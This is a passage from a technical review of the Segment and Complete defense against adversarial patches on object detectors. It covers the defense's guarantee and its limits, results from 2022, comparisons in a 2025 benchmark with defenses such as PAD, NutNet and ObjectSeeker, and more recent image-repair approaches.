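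### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the segmenter's error, and nothing bounds that error when someone attacks the segmenter. Self adversarial training makes large errors less likely but can't rule them out, and there is reason to think no training could. An attacker can fill a patch with any pixels, including a convincing picture of a dog, and a segmenter that marked every such picture would also mark real dogs.

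*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested SAC against attacks of roughly this kind, using two sets of natural-looking patches made with dog images. The area shared by SAC's masks and the patches, as a percentage of the area covered by either, was 0.07% for one set and 1.32% for the other. The segmenter must therefore have missed nearly all of these patches and given shape completion almost nothing to complete.

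*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a certified defense that avoids this dependence by not looking for the patch. It draws lines across the image and, for each line, blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other. A patch of reasonable size lies wholly inside some of the blacked-out areas, where it can't affect what the detector finds in the rest of the image. Xiang and colleagues can therefore prove, for particular objects, that no patch within the threat model can hide the object completely. With a square patch taking up 1% of the image, the proof held for 58.9% of objects when the patch had to stay far from them, but for only 18.0% when it could lie on top of them. The method also runs the detector on 120 masked copies of each image, while SAC runs it once.

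Two further limits are inferences from SAC's formulas, not results that Liu and colleagues report. The first concerns images with several patches, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed one patch per image. Because the distance is s² + N − 2I, the ratio can be below 1 only if the square contains more than half of all the marked pixels in the image. If there are two equal patches far apart and the segmenter marks both perfectly, no square contains more than half, so shape completion returns nothing. The raw mask would still remove both patches, but shape completion would not fill any holes in it.

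The other comes from the search for γ, which can stop on the wrong square. Suppose the segmenter marks only a 50-by-50 square in one corner of the 100-by-100 patch. The true square has a ratio of 0.75 and would pass if γ reached that value. But 50 is also on the list of sizes, and a 50-by-50 square placed on the marked area has a ratio of 0. The search therefore stops at 0.1, masks the marked area and a narrow margin around it, and leaves more than 70% of the patch in the image. With the search included, SAC guarantees full coverage only when the error is at most 0.1, the first value tried. Above that, full coverage depends on no other square passing at a smaller γ.

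An attacker could try to exploit this by letting the segmenter find a small square part of the patch. Liu and colleagues observed that attacks on the full defense produced patches with more structured noise than attacks on the segmenter alone did, but they did not attribute this to the search.

### After the patch is black

Covering the whole patch removes the attacker's pixels, but the detector can still get the image wrong. If the patch lies over a pedestrian, the black square hides the pedestrian too. The square can also cause a false detection. Liu and colleagues found that this happened more often on COCO, where black blocks resemble televisions, traffic lights and suitcases. In one of their examples, the detector reported a television. They suggest training the detector further on images with black blocks in random places, though this would lose some of the convenience of leaving the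 detector unchanged.

They also point out that blacking out a patch can destroy useful information. This doesn't happen when an attacker has replaced every pixel in the patch, as with a printed sticker, because none of the original scene remains there. But an attacker who edits a digital image may make only faint changes to escape the segmenter, which leaves much of the scene intact under the patch. Liu and colleagues propose reconstructing the area in such cases. The choice of filling made little difference for the patches in the 2025 benchmark. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares black, gray and reconstructed fillings across nine defenses. Black worked better than gray, while reconstruction helped some defenses and hurt others.

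## Tests of Segment and Complete, from 2022 to the 2025 benchmark

### The 2022 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested SAC on 1,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from xView. They put one square patch at a random position in each image and optimized its pixels with 200 steps of PGD to disrupt Faster R-CNN. The attack made a separate patch for each image and position, which makes it stronger than an attack that uses one patch everywhere. They ran three rounds with new positions and averaged the mAP. A detection counted as correct only if the area its box shared with the true box was at least half the area the two covered together.

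They compared Segment and Complete with AT and three defenses that clean the image before detection: JPEG compression; spatial smoothing, which evens out neighboring pixels; and local gradients smoothing (LGS), which smooths only areas where neighboring pixels differ sharply. The table gives mAP in percent for 100-by-100 patches. The ordinary attacks target only the detector.

| Defense | COCO clean | COCO ordinary | COCO adaptive | xView clean | xView ordinary | xView adaptive |
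|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| AT | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| JPEG | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

SAC was the only defense that left clean mAP unchanged. The other three cleaning methods lost most of their benefit under the adaptive attack, while SAC lost about one point on each dataset.

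An adaptive attack on SAC has to get gradients through several yes-or-no steps that have no usable gradient, such as checking whether a pixel scores above 0.5 or whether a square matches the raw mask closely enough. Liu and colleagues used Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's workaround, computing gradients as though each step left its input unchanged, but they sent no gradients through the search for γ. They also tried two alternatives on 200 xView images, one that extended the workaround to the search and one that replaced a yes-or-no step with a smooth approximation. Both were weaker than the original attack in most of the 48 settings tested, and at SAC's chosen setting they left mAP up to 2.7 points higher.

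These are reasonable attacks, but the people who ran them had also designed the defense. The AT baseline was also weak, so the 18.6% is a poor guide to what AT could achieve. Each model had only ten passes through the data, and the group acknowledged that longer training or better tuning might have helped but said it lacked the computing resources. *PBCAT* (2025) still described AT against physical attacks on detectors as little explored.

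### What each part adds

Liu and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack on versions of SAC with parts removed. With 100-by-100 patches on COCO, a segmenter trained only on ready-made patches scored 18.7%, about the same as AT. Most of the gain came from self adversarial training, which trains the segmenter against attacks on itself and raised the score to 40.5%. Adding shape completion raised it to 44.0%.

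On xView the corresponding scores were 11.1%, 15.4% and 22.1%, so shape completion added more than self adversarial training did, probably because the segmenter made more mistakes on overhead images and left more for shape completion to fix.

Further tests changed the attack while keeping it adaptive. SAC remained effective against rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses with the same number of pixels as the squares it had trained on. When the group limited how much each pixel in the patch could change, SAC did worse as the patches became too faint to see, but still much better than no defense. On COCO with 100-by-100 patches, the detector with SAC scored 44.1% mAP under the DPatch attack and 43.5% under MIM, compared with 29.1% and 14.2% without a defense. MIM is PGD with momentum added, so it is only a modest test of SAC against new attacks. SSD, the other detector, scored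 38.8% under PGD with SAC, compared with 44.4% on clean images.

### Printed patches in photographs

APRICOT has 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches but originally marked each patch only with a box. Liu and colleagues had three annotators outline the patches pixel by pixel and released the result as APRICOT-Mask. They trained the segmenter on photographs of 54 patches and tested SAC on the 138 photographs of the other six.

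Each patch was designed to make a detector report a particular object. An attack succeeded if Faster R-CNN reported that object with confidence above 0.30, in a box that overlapped the patch by at least 10%. SAC reduced the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. This is encouraging, but a difference of eight photographs is weak evidence.

It was also an easy test. The patches came from attacks on three other detectors, which may be why more than nine in ten failed even without a defense. The attack was not adaptive, because the people who made the patches weren't trying to defeat SAC.

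### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested SAC and 10 other defenses against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Their dataset, Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE), contains 94 types of patches and 94,000 images. They ran SAC with its original weights and settings rather than reimplementing it.

Most of the tests used hiding attacks, in which a patch on a person makes the detector miss that person. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced a defense called NutNet, distinguishes these from appearing attacks, in which the detector mistakes the patch for an object. The table covers the nine empirical defenses and gives average precision (AP) for detecting people, in percent, averaged over the attacks and all 11 detectors.

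| Defense | How it finds patches | AP under hiding attacks | Clean AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | Blocks that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.53 | 89.41 | 71 ms |
| PAD | Regions that differ from their surroundings in content and texture | 76.12 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained to draw boxes around patches | 75.94 | 92.68 | 459 ms |
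| LGS | Sharp changes between neighboring pixels | 71.58 | 86.64 | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | An extra "patch" class in a YOLO detector | 63.12 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| SAC | A trained segmenter and shape completion | 60.88 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | Regions with unusually high entropy (irregular detail) | 58.85 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 56.71 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
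| DIFFender | A diffusion model guided by text prompts | 56.23 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |

SAC was the fastest defense and again did not reduce accuracy on clean images, but it ranked sixth. One way to compare the two papers is by the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that each defense recovered. SAC recovered about 88% on COCO in 2022, under ordinary attacks with 100-by-100 patches, and about 49% in the benchmark. LGS went from 60% to 66%.

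SAC did no better against appearing attacks, where a lower AP is better because the detector should find no people. SAC reduced AP from 35.43% to 18.23% on YOLOv2, made almost no difference on YOLOv3, and raised AP from 2.99% to 7.01% on SSD. PAD and NutNet reduced AP to zero on all six detectors tested.

### Why SAC ranked lower

The two sets of experiments used different kinds of patches. SAC's segmenter was trained on noise-like patches, each made for a single image. The benchmark used universal patches, each made to work on many images, and its attacks included a penalty that makes patches smoother. Some attacks used generative models to produce natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs. The benchmark also scored only the detection of people and put a patch on every person, while Liu and colleagues had scored many kinds of objects and used one patch per image.

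The number of patches probably explains little. Under one attack on YOLOv3, AP with SAC fell from 61.92% with one patch to 57.33% with three, and AP with NutNet fell by a similar amount, from 87.42% to 82.09%.

LGS had also changed. According to Zheng and colleagues, smoothing alone is not enough to remove patches that are already smooth. For fairness, they used LGS only to locate the patches, then filled in the area as they did for the other defenses. Its high rank therefore shows that sharp pixel changes are a good clue to where a patch is. This doesn't contradict the original LGS's poor result in 2022.

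The best evidence that SAC was limited by its training data comes from retraining. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on part of APDE and tested it on two attacks left out of the training data. AP rose from 4.17% to 71.29% on AdvCloak and from 34.27% to 64.47% on AdvTshirt. Retraining on GAP, an older and smaller dataset, raised AP less, to 63.19% and 45.06%. The same kind of segmenter can evidently learn to find a much wider range of patches than the 2022 version could. However, these patches were made to fool detectors, so the gains don't show that retraining protects the segmenter from attacks aimed at it.

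Natural-looking patches had already caused problems for defenses. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reported that its patches got past SAC, and suggested that training on noise might be the reason. *NAPGuard* (2024) attributed the problems to both the patches' resemblance to ordinary images and their variety. Another common explanation was that natural-looking patches contain less of the fine detail that makes other patches detectable. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail, but in a statistical comparison, the natural-looking patches differed more from the other patches than those patches did from one another. This supports the view that a defense needs varied training examples.

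SAC failed to find these patches, but this is less dangerous in practice than it might seem because the patches were weaker attacks. The undefended detectors still scored 73.48% against one set and 71.23% against the other. SAC left both scores almost unchanged, while PAD raised them to 83.15% and 84.59%.

### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack that Liu and colleagues had published and concluded that it bypassed SAC easily. In the 2022 tests, the attack had lowered SAC's score by only about one point. Since the patches, images and detectors all differed, it isn't clear what made the attack so much more effective in 2025.

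The benchmark result suggests that the 2022 tests overstated SAC's robustness to an informed attacker. How to test such defenses was unsettled at the time. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) wrote in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* that adaptive attacks had made simple ways of cleaning up images largely ineffective, and that how to properly evaluate more complex ones was still an open question.

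PAD scored much better in the benchmark, but it was also harder to attack. It relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network for outlining objects, and Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through it. They instead made patches that blended in with their surroundings. DIFFender's randomness made it difficult to attack too. A lack of usable gradients can make a defense look stronger than it is, as it did for Defense-GAN. PAD may have a real advantage, but an attack built for it could still lower its score a great deal.

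### Physical tests and certified defenses

For physical tests, Zheng and colleagues chose 30 types of patches and took 540 frames with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels. The attacks weakened with distance. Defenses did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch, and they did better in brighter light. Defenses that had worked well on digital images generally worked here too. PAD was an exception because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them.

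The benchmark's two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, also scored higher than SAC in a restricted test with one patch. On YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored 69.16%, DetectorGuard 68.50%, and SAC 61.92%. The gap was smaller on Faster R-CNN, where ObjectSeeker scored 71.45% and SAC 67.35%. These scores measure performance under one known attack, not the proportion of detections covered by a proof. PAD and NutNet scored above 84% on both detectors, so the certified defenses' guarantees still came with a substantial loss of accuracy.

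### Repairing the image and testing elsewhere

Some recent defenses replace a patch with plausible image content, as Liu and colleagues suggested for faint patches. *Segment and Recover* (Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) locates patches without training a new model and then restores the pixels underneath.

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to redraw the whole image. It divides the image into a checkerboard and redraws each half of the squares using the other half as context. A patch usually changes more than the rest of the scene when redrawn, so the method sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed and keeps the new version only for the group that changed more. It always replaces some pixels, even in a clean image, but the replacements should look natural and do less harm than a black square. The defense reached 89.3% mAP on hiding attacks and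 lowered the success rate of untargeted appearing attacks to 24.8%.

The benchmark's leaders, PAD and NAPGuard, also have trouble in unfamiliar conditions. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested them on high-resolution driving images, where people and patches take up little of the scene. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians. NAPGuard's AP for locating patches was 99.46% on INRIA, one of the two datasets behind the benchmark, but about half that on the driving images.
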